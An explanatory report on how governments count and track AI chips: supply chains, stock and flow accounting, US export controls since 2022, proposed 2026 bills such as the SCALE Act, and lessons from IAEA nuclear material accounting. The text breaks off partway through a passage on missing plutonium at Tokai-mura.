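# Government monitoring of AI precursors: chip stocks, supply chains and technology trends

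## What AI precursors are and why governments want to count them

AI precursors are the inputs for building and running artificial intelligence (AI) systems: advanced chips, the factories and tools that make them, the data centres that house them, and the technical methods that determine how much work a chip can do. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) sorts the technical inputs into data, algorithms and computing power (usually called "compute"), and adds the people who use them. Data and algorithms are easy to copy and share, so they are hard to track. Compute comes from physical objects, and only a few companies can make the specialised chips used in large training runs. Such a run often needs thousands of these chips in a data centre that uses a great deal of power, so outsiders have a chance of noticing it.

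That is why governments that want to measure AI capability tend to start with chips. But chip counts can miss some capable systems. Sastry and colleagues note that some specialised systems do impressive things with far less compute than the largest models use.

### One chip's path to a data centre

Nvidia, the largest seller of AI chips, released the H200 in 2024. Nvidia designs the chip, and the Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC) fabricates it, printing many copies of the processor, or logic die, on a silicon wafer. TSMC makes roughly 90% of the world's most advanced chips, according to *American AI Companies Can’t Get Enough Chips* (2026), a report from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank. Chipmakers depend on a few toolmakers. CSIS's *Where the Chips Fall* lists five of them: ASML of the Netherlands, Tokyo Electron of Japan, and Applied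 Materials, Lam Research and KLA of the United States.

TSMC knows who ordered a wafer, but that customer may not be the company that will use the chip. According to Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI hardware, Google designs its own AI chip, the TPU, but Broadcom handles the physical design and places the orders with TSMC. Google then buys the finished chips from Broadcom.

Each H200 also needs six stacks of high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which feeds data to the logic die. SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron dominate the memory industry. They can presumably tell which chip designer their stacks are for, but they have little commercial reason to learn who buys the finished product. The die and the memory are joined in packaging, and nearly every major AI chip is packaged using a TSMC process called CoWoS (chip-on-wafer-on-substrate). TSMC could therefore, in principle, count almost all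 the finished AI chips that leave factories outside China, though it would not know where most of them end up.

A packaged chip then goes into a server, often with seven others. Nvidia sells some complete servers itself, but companies such as Dell and Supermicro assemble or sell most of them. Nvidia's own H100 servers made up about 20% of its data centre revenue, according to a 2023 article that Epoch AI cites. When Nvidia sells to a server maker, the server maker has the final customer's name, and Nvidia relies on it to pass that on.

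The last buyer of AI chips is usually a cloud or internet company. Microsoft, Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Oracle together planned almost $700 billion of capital spending for 2026, most of it on AI infrastructure. The operator of a data centre knows where its chips are and who pays to use them, although that customer may be a front. *A Changing Export Control Landscape* (Tang and Tran, 2026), a memo from the Institute for Security and Technology, cites reports that actors linked to China rented compute through intermediaries that hid their identity. If an owner resells a server, nobody further up the supply chain automatically finds out.

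### Stock, flow and the units of counting

A stock is the number of chips in existence at a date. A flow is the number that companies make, move or retire over a period. For a single country the two fit together as

$$S_t = S_{t-1} + M_t + I_t - X_t - R_t$$

where $S_t$ is the stock at the end of the period, $M_t$ the chips made at home, $I_t$ the chips brought in (legally or otherwise), $X_t$ the chips sent out and $R_t$ the chips retired. For the whole world, imports and exports cancel and only production and retirement remain.

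Analysts build the stock by adding up yearly flows, so an error in any year's flow carries into the total. *Should the US Sell Hopper Chips to China?* (2025), from the Institute for Progress (IFP), another Washington think tank, estimated a total of 3.56 million Hopper-generation chips (H100, H200 and the H800 variant for China): 900,000 up to the end of 2023, 2.5 million in 2024 and 160,000 in 2025. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said in late 2025 that the company had shipped 4 million Hoppers, not counting China. That is 440,000 more than IFP's total, and the gap would be larger if IFP had also left out the H800s.

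Ignoring retired chips has a fairly small effect on estimates of the total stock. *AI Chip Sales*, a public database from Epoch AI, counts chips delivered and ready to install and does not subtract those that owners have scrapped. Epoch AI argues that recent shipments far exceed old ones. CNAS estimates that production of AI compute more than triples each year. If it exactly tripled, the last two years' output would make up eight ninths of everything ever made. If growth slowed, leaving scrapped chips in the count would cause a larger error.

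Adding up chips also requires a common unit, since one chip may do fifteen times the work of another. Epoch AI uses the H100-equivalent: take a chip's peak speed on 8-bit numbers, divide it by the H100's, and multiply by the number of chips. Here is an invented set of 18,000 chips, with speeds from IFP. (The speed of Huawei's Ascend 910C follows from IFP's finding that the H200 is about 32% faster.)

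| Chip | Number | 8-bit speed, trillion operations per second | H100s per chip | H100-equivalents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia Blackwell (average) | 1,000 | 4,500 | 2.27 | 2,270 |
| Nvidia H200 | 2,000 | 1,979 | 1.00 | 2,000 |
| Huawei Ascend 910C | 5,000 | about 1,500 | 0.76 | 3,790 |
| Nvidia H20 | 10,000 | 296 | 0.15 | 1,500 |
| Total | 18,000 | | | 9,560 |

The H20s make up more than half of the chips and about 16% of the compute. On the same scale, Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer* puts the world's cumulative total above 15 million H100-equivalents. The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* dates that figure to January 2026.

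The unit doesn't account for memory. An H200 counts as one H100, but Nvidia says its larger, faster memory lets it serve some language models up to twice as fast. The H20 looks weak in the table, but IFP considers it highly competitive for its price at some kinds of inference (running a trained model). A government that wants to know how many users a rival can serve would also need a column for memory bandwidth.

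US export rules use a different unit, total processing performance (TPP), which is a chip's speed multiplied by the number of bits in each number it processes. The H200's TPP is 1,979 × 8, or about 15,800. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the part of the US Commerce Department that licenses exports and enforces export controls, sorts chips by TPP. Licence applicants must state the total TPP of each item they want to export, summed chip by chip, according to CustomsMobile's copy of the regulation.

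For chips that compute at the same bit width, TPP and H100-equivalents give the same ranking and ratios. They differ when a new generation adds a narrower number format. Nvidia's GB300 reaches 5,000 trillion operations per second at 8 bits and 15,000 at 4 bits, so its TPP is 40,000 at 8 bits (2.5 times an H200's) and 60,000 at 4 bits (3.8 times). IFP thinks the higher figure is misleading for now because, as of December 2025, it had found no leading company using the extra 4-bit speed to train its models.

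### US chip controls since 2022

The US government's interest in these numbers grew with its export controls. In October 2022 the Commerce Department cut off China's access to high-end AI chips such as Nvidia's A100, as Built In's *A Guide to How America Controls Nvidia Chip Exports to China* recounts. The controls also covered chipmaking tools and their components, to keep Chinese firms from making such chips at home.

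Nvidia responded with the A800 and H800, variants that complied with the rules. In October 2023, BIS rewrote the definition of a controlled chip to cover these variants too (Federal Register, *Implementation of Additional Export Controls*, 2023). Nvidia then began shipping the much slower H20 in February 2024. In April 2025 the government told Nvidia that the H20 also needed a licence, and in July Huang said that deliveries would resume after an agreement with the Trump administration, according to a timeline from Caixin Global (2025).

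A larger reversal followed on 8 December 2025, when President Trump announced that Nvidia could sell the H200 to China in exchange for a 25% fee to the government, according to a legal analysis on JD Supra. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) put the decision into effect on 15 January 2026. BIS had presumed that it would deny license applications for these exports. It now reviews them case by case if the chip's TPP is below 21,000 and its memory bandwidth is below 6,500 gigabytes per second. The H200 meets these limits, but Blackwell chips such as the GB300 do not.

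Permission to sell did not by itself get chips into China. CNAS reports that uncertainty over the rules had stalled sales when Nvidia moved some of its TSMC capacity from the H200 to its next generation in March 2026. Tang and Tran write that Beijing approved imports selectively, sometimes on condition that the buyer also purchase Chinese chips.

The set of chips barred to China changed several times in a little over three years, sometimes even though no chips had moved. A count of controlled chips from 2023 would therefore measure something different from a count from 2026. Comparing them requires a record of chips by model, with each model's performance.

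### Four purposes, four numbers

Enforcing export controls requires tracking individual chips. BIS needs to know whether the H200s it licensed for one buyer are still with that buyer. A national total is almost useless for this, because it would not change if 10,000 of a country's million chips were diverted to other users within its borders.

To warn of a rival's progress, a government needs to estimate the total capacity that the rival's developers can use, measured in compute rather than chips. The total has to include domestic production, licensed imports, smuggled chips and capacity rented abroad. Most leading AI developers do not own the chips they use, as Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* points out, so ownership is a poor guide to this total. Epoch AI has since published separate estimates of use in *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026).

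A rough total is enough, but estimates of China's output have varied too widely to provide even that. The US Commerce Department put Huawei's 2025 output of Ascend chips at 200,000, while the investment research firm Bernstein estimated 700,000 and the chip research firm SemiAnalysis about 805,000. Epoch AI suggests that the Commerce Department's figure may cover only chips made entirely within China's own supply chain. If so, it reflects what Chinese industry made on its own but is a poor guide to how much compute Chinese developers received.

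To plan domestic supply, the US government would want to know how many chips American buyers have on order, and whether there is enough wafer, memory and packaging capacity to fill those orders in a year when, CNAS argues, production had become the tightest limit on the AI build-out. Under the January 2026 rule, an exporter must show that sales to China will not delay American orders, and its shipments of a chip to China may not exceed 50% of its shipments of the same chip to US customers. Tang and Tran cite an estimate that the policy would let China buy just under a million H200s, which implies US shipments of just under two million. Epoch AI's *AI chip components documentation* converts chip volumes into the memory, packaging and wafers they consume, which could help test whether sales to China would delay American orders.

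Verifying a future agreement would be the most demanding use. Suppose two states each promised to hold no more than one million H100-equivalents. Most of Epoch AI's chip estimates could be off by a factor of about 1.5 in either direction. An estimate of one million would then be compatible with a true count of 670,000 or 1.5 million, so it could not show whether a state had kept its promise or exceeded the limit by half. A verifier would need to count declared chips almost exactly and establish a maximum for the number of undeclared ones. Sastry and colleagues discuss an international chip registry for such purposes and list leaks of commercial and strategic secrets among the risks.

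### Companies hold the data, agencies hold the question

Most of the figures above are based on information that companies chose to disclose. Amazon's Trainium2 chip shows why such disclosures are valuable. Epoch AI first estimated from satellite images, company statements and analysts' reports that 2.5 million of the chips existed. In its February 2026 earnings release, Amazon said the number was 1.4 million, and Epoch AI replaced its estimate, which had been too high by a factor of about 1.8, with the company's figure.

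BIS can compel some disclosure through licensing. An applicant for an H200 licence must report how many units it has shipped to American customers and list remote users that are located in, or have parent companies from, China and several other countries. BIS learns nothing this way about smugglers who never apply for a licence or about sales that don't need one, such as Huawei's sales of Ascend chips in Shenzhen. Several of the companies with the best data on chip production, including TSMC, SK Hynix and Samsung, are also not American.

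The intelligence agencies, which the Director of National Intelligence (DNI) coordinates, judge what foreign states can do. Tang and Tran ask whether those agencies are now best placed to make enforcement credible, since the controls increasingly depend on timely, detailed information about what happens to a chip after its sale. They leave the question open, but the agencies seem unlikely to manage that alone. An analyst who finds 20,000 Nvidia chips in a Chinese data centre cannot tell how many arrived illegally without knowing how many Nvidia and its partners sold, to whom, and under which licence.

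## What a tracking mandate would require

The *Semiconductor Controls Adjusted to Limit Exports Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026), or SCALE Act, is a bill now before Congress that would require the Commerce Department and the Director of National Intelligence to pool their agencies' information and estimate how much AI hardware China and several other countries can use. It would then tie export limits to that estimate. The discussion draft is dated 14 April 2026, and John Moolenaar, chairman of the House Select Committee on China, introduced the bill as H.R. 8306 the next day. In the committee's press release, *Moolenaar Introduces SCALE Act To Create Objective Chip Export Standards* (2026), he argued that export controls should rest on "objective metrics".

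As of June, the bill had no co-sponsors and had not moved since its introduction, according to the American Institute of Physics' bill tracker entry, *Semiconductor Controls Adjusted to Limit Exports (SCALE) Act of 2026* (2026). Its chances look poor, but it specifies a count in far more detail than the bills that have advanced.

### What Commerce and the DNI would have to count

Commerce and the DNI would have 180 days to publish the metrics they will count in. These must include processing power, interconnect bandwidth (how fast chips exchange data with each other) and memory bandwidth. Within another 90 days they would send Congress a report with an estimate, on each metric, of:

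- the AI hardware installed in each country of concern, quarter by quarter, split into hardware from those countries' own designers and imports
- the hardware installed elsewhere that an "entity of concern" owns or controls
- the hardware installed elsewhere, under other ownership, that entities of concern can legally use by remote access
- the sum of all this, as a percentage of the AI hardware in the United States.

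The countries of concern are China (with Hong Kong and Macau), Cuba, Iran, North Korea and Russia, plus any other country under a US arms embargo that the State Department designates. The report would also break down the American stock by the designers' home countries and compare the best chip from an entity of concern with the state of the art.

Using several metrics would give a fairer picture of chips like the H20, which look weak when measured by processing power alone. But Commerce could not change the metrics until two years after the first assessment, and a new number format could spread through the industry in that time. Either of two congressional committees could then block a change by objecting in writing, though that veto might not survive a court challenge, since the Supreme Court struck down a one-house veto in *INS v. Chadha* in 1983.

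The import count would include smuggled chips, because the draft counts all imported hardware, licensed or not. Commerce's records would cover licensed imports. Estimates of the rest would have to come from intelligence or from subtracting known sales from known production.

For chips held abroad, the agencies would need to know who owns each company as well as how many chips it has. Entities of concern include any company in which people or firms from the listed countries together hold more than 10% of the ultimate beneficial ownership. If Chinese investors raised their stake in a hypothetical Singaporean data centre company from 9% to 11%, the company's 50,000 chips would all be added to the estimate of chips held by entities of concern, even though none had moved.

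Remote access is even harder to measure because the draft doesn't explain how to count chips in a shared cloud. If a provider in Malaysia runs 400,000 chips and Chinese customers rent 90,000 of them, the amount "legally available" to those customers could be either number.

The word "legally" in the draft could also make the reported figure misleading. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Commerce issued an interim rule on 16 November 2026 to address Chinese developers' use of restricted chips in overseas data centres. A rule like that would lower the reported figure as soon as it took effect, even if some customers kept renting under other names.

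The percentage also needs an American total. The draft defines it as hardware "physically present in and intended for use within" the country. That leaves out chips American companies run in Ireland or Malaysia, and perhaps some chips in Texas that serve customers abroad. The draft doesn't say who would supply the data. It gives neither Commerce nor the DNI any new power to demand records from chip owners, and the DNI has no existing power to compel companies.

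### From the count to an export limit

Commerce would have a year from enactment to turn the findings into an export limit, and would have to reset it at least annually. The steps run in this order:

1. **The 25% production test.** Commerce takes each AI chip that an entity of concern produces and asks whether sustained serial production could meet at least 25% of the estimated annual demand from all entities of concern. Prototypes and small runs don't count.
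2. **The 110% performance limit.** Commerce finds the most capable chip that passes the production test and sets the export limit at no more than 110% of its performance. It denies licences for anything better. If no chip passes, it denies all licences, including those for remote access.
3. **The 5% stock ceiling.** For a chip within the limit, Commerce presumes denial if approval would push the adversaries' total hardware above 5% of the American total.

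The reasoning behind the 110% limit is commercial as well as military. The draft's statement of policy includes keeping rivals reliant on American hardware and crowding their producers out of their home markets. An American chip slightly better than the best one China can mass-produce might do that while giving Chinese buyers little they could not already get. The 5% ceiling works against these aims because Chinese-made chips count towards it. If Huawei and its Chinese competitors fill the 5%, there is no room left for American exports to displace them.

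The limit could not fall from one year to the next unless Commerce told Congress of a specific threat. Under a separate clause, nothing in the act directs Commerce to approve a licence. Evidence that Chinese chips have improved could therefore permit a sale, though Commerce could still refuse it.

Here is the production test with invented numbers. Entities of concern want 2 million AI chips a year, so a chip passes if its makers can produce 500,000. China makes two models:

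| Invented chip | TPP | Estimated yearly output | Share of demand | Passes? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 16,000 | 480,000 | 24% | No |
| Model B | 10,000 | 700,000 | 35% | Yes |

Model B sets the limit, at up to 11,000 (110% of 10,000). An H200, with a TPP of about 15,800, is over the limit, so Commerce denies the licence. If the true output of Model A is 520,000, about 8% more than the estimate, Model A passes, the limit can rise to 17,600, and the H200 falls below it on processing power. Lowering the demand estimate by 5%, to 1.9 million, would have the same effect even if the output estimate were right.

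Demand is probably the less certain of the two numbers. Analysts can at least look for evidence of production in wafers and memory, but demand depends on price, on which American chips are for sale and on what Beijing lets its companies buy. The draft also doesn't specify whether to measure demand in chips or in processing power, and a weak chip with high sales could pass one version of the test and fail the other.

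Published estimates of Chinese output differ by far more than 8%. Huawei's 2025 output would equal 10% of the same hypothetical demand on the Commerce Department's estimate, 35% on Bernstein's and 40% on SemiAnalysis's. These figures cover the whole Ascend family, but the test applies to one model at a time, so the shares it measures would be lower. If the Commerce figure is as narrow as Epoch AI suspects, it is also the closest to the draft's definition of indigenous production, which excludes chips that a Chinese company designs but a foreign factory makes.

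The ceiling is just as sensitive. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that the United States has 20 million H100-equivalents, which puts the ceiling at 1 million. The agencies estimate that the adversaries have 850,000: 450,000 they made themselves, 250,000 they imported, 60,000 they own abroad and 90,000 they rent. Nvidia applies to sell another 100,000 H200s.

| Case (all numbers invented) | Adversary stock after the sale | US stock | Share | Presumption of denial? |
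|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agencies' estimate | 950,000 | 20 million | 4.8% | No |
| Estimate missed 60,000 smuggled chips | 1,010,000 | 20 million | 5.1% | Yes |
| US stock is really 18.5 million | 950,000 | 18.5 million | 5.1% | Yes |
| Whole 400,000-chip cloud counts as accessible | 1,260,000 | 20 million | 6.3% | Yes |
| Adversary stock is really 1.5 times the estimate | 1,375,000 | 20 million | 6.9% | Yes |
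| Adversary stock is really the estimate divided by 1.5 | 667,000 | 20 million | 3.3% | No |

An undercount of more than 50,000 chips, about 6% of the adversaries' stock, would change the answer. Epoch AI's usual margin of error, a factor of 1.5, is far wider. Outdated totals would also cause errors: if the American stock tripled each year, a three-month-old total would be about 24% too low.

Legally, though, the ceiling applies to the "aggregate estimated amount" of hardware, so an estimate that was too low would still count until someone discovered the error. An official who picked a number from within a plausible range would in effect be deciding whether to grant the licence. The draft doesn't require error ranges, although intelligence analysts normally have to state how uncertain their judgments are.

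The ceiling might have constrained China from the first day. Five percent of Epoch AI's world total for January 2026 is about 750,000 H100-equivalents, and the ceiling would have been lower because many of those chips are outside the United States. SemiAnalysis's estimate of Huawei's 2025 output comes to about 610,000 H100-equivalents if every chip was a 910C, not counting earlier years, imports or rented capacity. The Commerce Department's estimate comes to about 150,000. If the higher estimate is right, China was probably close to the ceiling or past it when Moolenaar introduced the bill.

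The draft is unclear about what happens once the stock exceeds 5%. It presumes denial where approving a licence "would cause" the stock to exceed that level, which approval can't do if the stock is already above it. Commerce would presumably deny the licence anyway, since the statement of policy aims to keep rivals from approaching parity with the United States.

### A DNI assessment before each licence

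The Senate Select Committee on Intelligence's *Intelligence Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026) reached the Senate as S. 4615 on 20 May 2026. Section 709 would make the DNI responsible for a written assessment, but not a count of chip stocks, at least 90 days before Commerce grants a licence to export AI technology or the United States joins an AI agreement with a foreign government. The National Intelligence Council, which writes joint assessments for the intelligence agencies, would prepare the assessment with the CIA, the National Security Agency and the State Department's intelligence bureau.

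The section lists ten topics. Many concern the recipient country: how good its export controls are, what dealings it has with China and Russia, whether it has passed AI technology to them, and what it is likely to use the technology for. The assessment must also estimate how further spread of the technology would affect the American lead. The topics most relevant to tracking concern the agencies, which would have to assess whether they and American companies could detect leaks in "near real-time", and specify how they would check that a licence holder keeps to its conditions.

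Section 709 applies to "artificial intelligence technology", which covers advanced chips and the computers that contain them, chipmaking equipment and the weights of American models (the numbers a model learns in training). It has no exception for allies or small orders. If a single etching machine bound for the Netherlands needed a licence, it would need the same assessment and the same 90 days as 100,000 H200s bound for China. Writing these assessments might be manageable for China alone. Lau and colleagues cite a *New York Times* investigation that found Commerce had approved about two dozen Chinese companies to buy H200s or assemble servers with them. Worldwide, the National Intelligence Council would probably have to write short, repetitive assessments, or exporters would have to wait much longer than 90 days.

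The DNI would have no veto, because Commerce could grant the licence whatever the assessment found. The assessment would go to the President and the congressional intelligence committees, and the section doesn't list Commerce as a recipient. But the section sets no deadline for the assessment, and the 90 days can't start without it, so a slow DNI could still hold up a sale that Commerce wanted to approve.

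The closest precedent is the Nuclear Proliferation Assessment Statement. Under section 123 of the Atomic Energy Act, the United States needs a cooperation agreement with a country before American companies can export reactors or nuclear fuel to it. The Secretary of State gives the President the unclassified assessment statement, which analyses whether the agreement meets the act's conditions and whether its safeguards can keep American help out of military programmes. The National Security Act also requires the DNI to provide a "comprehensive analysis" of the partner's export control system, covering its dealings with countries of proliferation concern and any actual or suspected transfers to them. Section 709 uses much of the same language, with AI technology in place of nuclear technology.

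The nuclear statement has two advantages. It covers a whole agreement, which may last for decades, so the agencies write few of them and don't need a new one for each export under the agreement. The agencies can also test the agreement against fixed conditions, including international safeguards on the partner's nuclear material and an American right to refuse retransfers. Section 709 lists topics for the DNI to discuss but sets no standard that a recipient must meet, and no international inspectorate counts AI chips. Congress has 90 days of continuous session to review a nuclear agreement and can block it by joint resolution, while Section 709 informs the intelligence committees without giving them a vote.

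The committee's *Report to Accompany S. 4615, Intelligence Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026), dated 5 August, summarises section 709 as a duty attached to licences and leaves out the international agreements. The House Intelligence Committee has passed its own version of the bill. Federal News Network's *AI, audits and OSINT featured in House intel bill* does not include an assessment before chip exports among that version's main provisions. The House bill would require the DNI to tell Congress how much money and how many staff the agencies devote to open-source intelligence (analysis of public and commercially available information). That could matter indirectly, since most published chip estimates rely on such sources.

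### The chip bills in the 2027 defence bill

The measures closest to becoming law are in the annual defence bill, the National Defense Authorization Act. The House Armed Services Committee approved its version on 4 June 2026, according to Roll Call's *Fiscal 2027 NDAA approved by House Armed Services Committee* (2026). Cooper and Burke's *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization* (2026) reports that the full House and the Senate Armed Services Committee had each passed a version by mid-October.

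House and Senate leaders then negotiated a final text. Maggie Eastland reported, in an article that Business Standard carried on 4 December, that they had agreed to attach the AI OVERWATCH Act, the Chip Security Act (which would require location tracking or inventory monitoring for exported chips) and the MATCH Act. Senate Banking Committee chairman Tim Scott, the last lawmaker whose approval they needed, had agreed the day before. Congress still had to pass the package and the President had to sign it. In 2025 Nvidia, with White House backing, had successfully lobbied to strip a related measure, the GAIN AI Act, from that year's defence bill.

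The AI OVERWATCH Act would give the DNI several supporting roles. They appear in the U.S. House of Representatives' *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (2026), which Brian Mast, chairman of the House Foreign Affairs Committee, proposed for the defence bill in late June. The amendment doesn't use the AI OVERWATCH name, but its content matches the act. Commerce would have to write an "American Artificial Intelligence Victory Strategy" with four other agency heads and in coordination with the DNI. The strategy would have to assess the number and quality of advanced chips China makes in fiscal years 2026 and 2027, compared with output in the United States and allied countries, and determine whether China would slow its own chip programme if it could buy American chips.

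That is an estimate of chip flow for two years, a much smaller task than the SCALE Act's running count of chip stock. But Commerce would have to deny every licence application for covered chips to countries of concern, within one business day, until 14 days after Congress receives the strategy. An administration that wanted to sell chips to China would therefore have a strong reason to finish the estimate, and perhaps to sacrifice accuracy for speed.

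Commerce would have to compare chip stocks later, when it wants to approve a licence. It would have to give Congress 30 days' notice and certify that the sale would not harm the American advantage in "total nationally-installed processing power capacity". This resembles the SCALE Act's percentage test, but without the 5% figure. Commerce would have to send Congress its underlying analysis, but could define harm itself. It would also have to assess how the sale would affect American leadership in AI. The DNI could attach an alternative assessment, which would give Congress a written record of any disagreement between Commerce and the intelligence agencies.

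The amendment would also produce some data about American companies. A "trusted United States person" could ship chips to many countries without the usual licences if it kept at least half of its total processing performance in the United States and limited ownership from countries of concern to 10%. To show that it qualified, a cloud company would have to add up its chips by location and confirm the result each year through an audit or attestation.

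The final text may differ from Mast's amendment. Lau and colleagues describe a revised AI OVERWATCH Act that would indefinitely bar China from buying the most advanced chips or using them remotely. Eastland describes a block on Blackwell-class chips for at least 18 months, with provisions against remote access. He also reports that late changes to the three bills were minimal.

The MATCH Act covers chipmaking machines, which determine how much China can produce for itself. The version introduced in April, described in Broadband Breakfast's *Bipartisan Bill Targets China’s Access to U.S. Semiconductor Technology* (2026), would restrict sales of deep ultraviolet lithography systems (which print circuit patterns on wafers) and advanced etching tools. Allies would have 150 days to adopt similar limits, after which Washington could apply its own rules to foreign-made equipment that uses American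 technology. The bill would also shift controls from individual factories to whole companies, naming Huawei, SMIC and three others, because Chinese firms could buy tools for an older plant and move them to an advanced one.

That shift changes what officials must track. Controls on particular factories work only if officials know where each tool is. Controls on a company still require them to know who owns what, but not which of the company's plants a tool is in. Eastland reports that late changes softened the bill, so that toolmakers such as ASML would need US permission to service restricted machines instead of being banned from doing so. The permission requirement would also help anyone estimating Chinese output, because Commerce would learn from each repair application that the machine exists, who has it and perhaps where it is.

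The SCALE Act is not one of the three bills Eastland describes. If the package passes as she describes it, Commerce may have to estimate Chinese chip production and judge the relative stocks behind each licence, but no law would require the full accounts set out in Moolenaar's draft.

### Asking companies at home

All of these bills focus on chips abroad. A short-lived American rule would have gathered data on chips at home, including some of the data needed for the SCALE Act's American total. In October 2023, President Biden's Executive Order 14110 directed Commerce to require anyone who acquired, developed or possessed a large computing cluster to report its existence, location and computing power. The order relied on the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets the government demand information from industry.

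The initial threshold was a theoretical capacity of 10^20 operations per second in a single data centre with fast internal networking. An H100 performs about 1.979 × 10^15 operations per second at 8 bits, so the threshold works out as

$$\frac{10^{20}}{1.979 \times 10^{15}} \approx 50{,}500 \text{ H100s.}$$

At 16 bits, where the chip runs at half the speed, it would take about 101,000 H100s to reach the threshold. The order didn't specify which number format to use. A company with ten separate data centres of 40,000 H100s each would have owned 400,000 and reported none. The design was reasonable for spotting sites that could train the largest models, but as a national count it would have missed many chips. A lower threshold could have fixed much of that problem.

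BIS proposed a rule in September 2024 that would have made the reports quarterly, but had not finalized it when President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025. The order had also told Commerce to propose requiring American cloud companies to report foreign customers who rented enough computing power to train large models that could be used for malicious cyber activity. These reports would have provided direct evidence for the SCALE Act's remote-access figure, at least for American clouds.

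The European Union monitors chip supply for a different purpose, to warn of shortages like the one that stopped car production lines in 2021. That shortage led to the EU's Chips Act, in force since September 2023. Under the Act, the European Commission maps the EU's semiconductor sector, identifies weak points and tracks early-warning indicators with a board of member states. National authorities watch for disruptions and keep in touch with the main companies.

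Companies provide most of the information voluntarily in normal times. If the member states declare a crisis through the Council, the Commission can require companies in the supply chain to disclose their production capabilities, capacity and current disruptions. It can fine a company up to €300,000 for supplying false information intentionally or through gross negligence. In September 2025 the Commission opened a consultation on revising the act.

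€300,000 is a small sum for a large chipmaker. The bigger difference from the SCALE Act is what officials would learn. European monitoring follows supply across the whole industry, including the cheap chips in cars and washing machines. Officials could use it to spot a coming shortage of packaging capacity that would delay AI chips, but it doesn't cover who owns or rents the finished chips.

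## Nuclear material accounting and what carries over to chips

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) has checked stocks of plutonium and uranium since the 1960s to verify that states don't turn civilian nuclear material into weapons. Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty, in force since 1970, member states without nuclear weapons must accept IAEA safeguards (accounts backed by inspections) on all their nuclear material in peaceful use. No international body counts AI chips, but several researchers want to account for them in a similar way.

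### How the IAEA keeps its accounts

The accounts begin with the companies that run nuclear plants, which divide each plant into material balance areas. The *Safeguards Glossary* (IAEA, 2022) defines these as areas where the operator can measure everything that enters or leaves and determine the stock inside. A fuel store might be one area and a chemical processing line another.

For each area, the operator keeps a ledger of receipts, shipments and losses, backed by documents such as weighing records and laboratory results. The operator works out the expected stock from this ledger and, typically once a year, measures the actual stock.

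The national authority passes the figures to the IAEA. Inspectors compare them with the plant's own records and then test some of the material. They can count and weigh containers, measure their radiation from outside, or send a small sample to a laboratory. The IAEA also matches one state's reported shipments against another's reported receipts, and twice a year it tells the states what it found.

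Between visits, inspectors rely on seals and cameras. A seal shows whether anyone has opened a container, and some seals log each opening electronically. If the seal is intact, inspectors have less need to measure the contents again. A broken seal doesn't prove that anyone took anything, so inspectors remeasure the contents to check.

The IAEA plans inspections around the significant quantity, the approximate amount of nuclear material from which the possibility of making one bomb cannot be ruled out. It also considers how long a state would need to turn the material into metal bomb parts. The timeliness goals below come from *Can Nuclear Fuel Production in Iran and Elsewhere Be Safeguarded Against Diversion?* (Lyman, 2005), and the other figures come from the IAEA.

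| Material | Significant quantity | Time to make bomb parts | Goal for detecting a diversion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plutonium or highly enriched uranium, not irradiated | 8 kg of plutonium or 25 kg of uranium-235 | 7–10 days from metal, 1–3 weeks from compounds | 1 month |
| The same materials in irradiated fuel | 8 kg of plutonium or 25 kg of uranium-235 | 1–3 months | 3 months |
| Natural or low-enriched uranium | 75 kg of uranium-235 | 3–12 months | 1 year |

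The one-month goal is already too slow for plutonium metal, which a prepared state could shape into bomb parts in ten days. The IAEA may relax the goals further for states where it has found no sign of undeclared material.

### The material balance and its error

At the end of each period the operator closes the balance:

$$\text{MUF} = S_{\text{open}} + A - R - S_{\text{close}}$$

Material unaccounted for (MUF) is the opening stock plus additions, minus removals and the closing stock that the operator measured. Suppose a plant opens the year with 1,000 kg of plutonium, adds 8,000 kg, ships out 7,900 kg and measures 1,060 kg at the end. The plant should have 1,100 kg according to its ledger, so the MUF is 40 kg, or five significant quantities of 8 kg each.

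Whether 40 kg of MUF is worrying depends on the facility. In a store of sealed fuel assemblies, MUF should be zero because inspectors count whole items. A reprocessing plant dissolves used fuel in acid to extract the plutonium. Some MUF is expected there because some of the plutonium sticks to pipes or goes out with the waste, and every measurement has an error.

The IAEA expects an uncertainty of about 1% (one standard deviation) when the operator of a plant of this kind closes a balance. Japan's Rokkasho plant is designed to handle about 8 tonnes of plutonium a year. One percent of that is 80 kg, or ten significant quantities, so a 40 kg gap there would be well within normal error.

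The amount that inspectors could reliably detect is larger still. To keep false alarms to 5%, they have to set the alarm at 1.645 standard deviations. A real loss then has to exceed the alarm level by another 1.645 standard deviations to have a 95% chance of setting it off:

$$(1.645 + 1.645) \times 0.01 \times 8{,}000 \text{ kg} \approx 263 \text{ kg.}$$

Lyman recounts that Marvin Miller of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology made this calculation in 1990 with a slightly lower throughput and got 246 kg, enough for more than 30 bombs. The IAEA had once used the same formula as a working standard but left it out of the inspection criteria it issued in 1991. Lyman suggests that dropping it helped conceal how poor the accounting was. The expected uncertainty for these plants was 1% when Miller wrote and still 1% in the IAEA's 2022 glossary.

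If Rokkasho closed its material balance every week, about 154 kg would pass through in each period, and the smallest detectable loss would fall to about 5 kg. But emptying, cleaning and measuring a large plant takes about a week. Operators can instead estimate the material inside running equipment, but this adds error.

Weekly balances are also less effective against slow theft, since a thief could take a kilogram a week without setting off the weekly alarm. Inspectors can add up the weekly results to look for such a pattern. If the measurement errors are random, they partly cancel, and a loss of about 37 kg over the year becomes detectable. If a badly calibrated instrument makes the same error every week, the errors add up, and the loss must again reach 263 kg to be detectable.

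### Missing plutonium at Tokai-mura and Sellafield

In January 2003 Japan admitted that it had measured 206 kg less plutonium at its older reprocessing plant, at Tokai-mura, than the estimates for the incoming fuel implied. The plant had extracted 6,890 kg since 1977, according to the newspaper Dawn, so the gap was about 3%, or more than 25 significant quantities.

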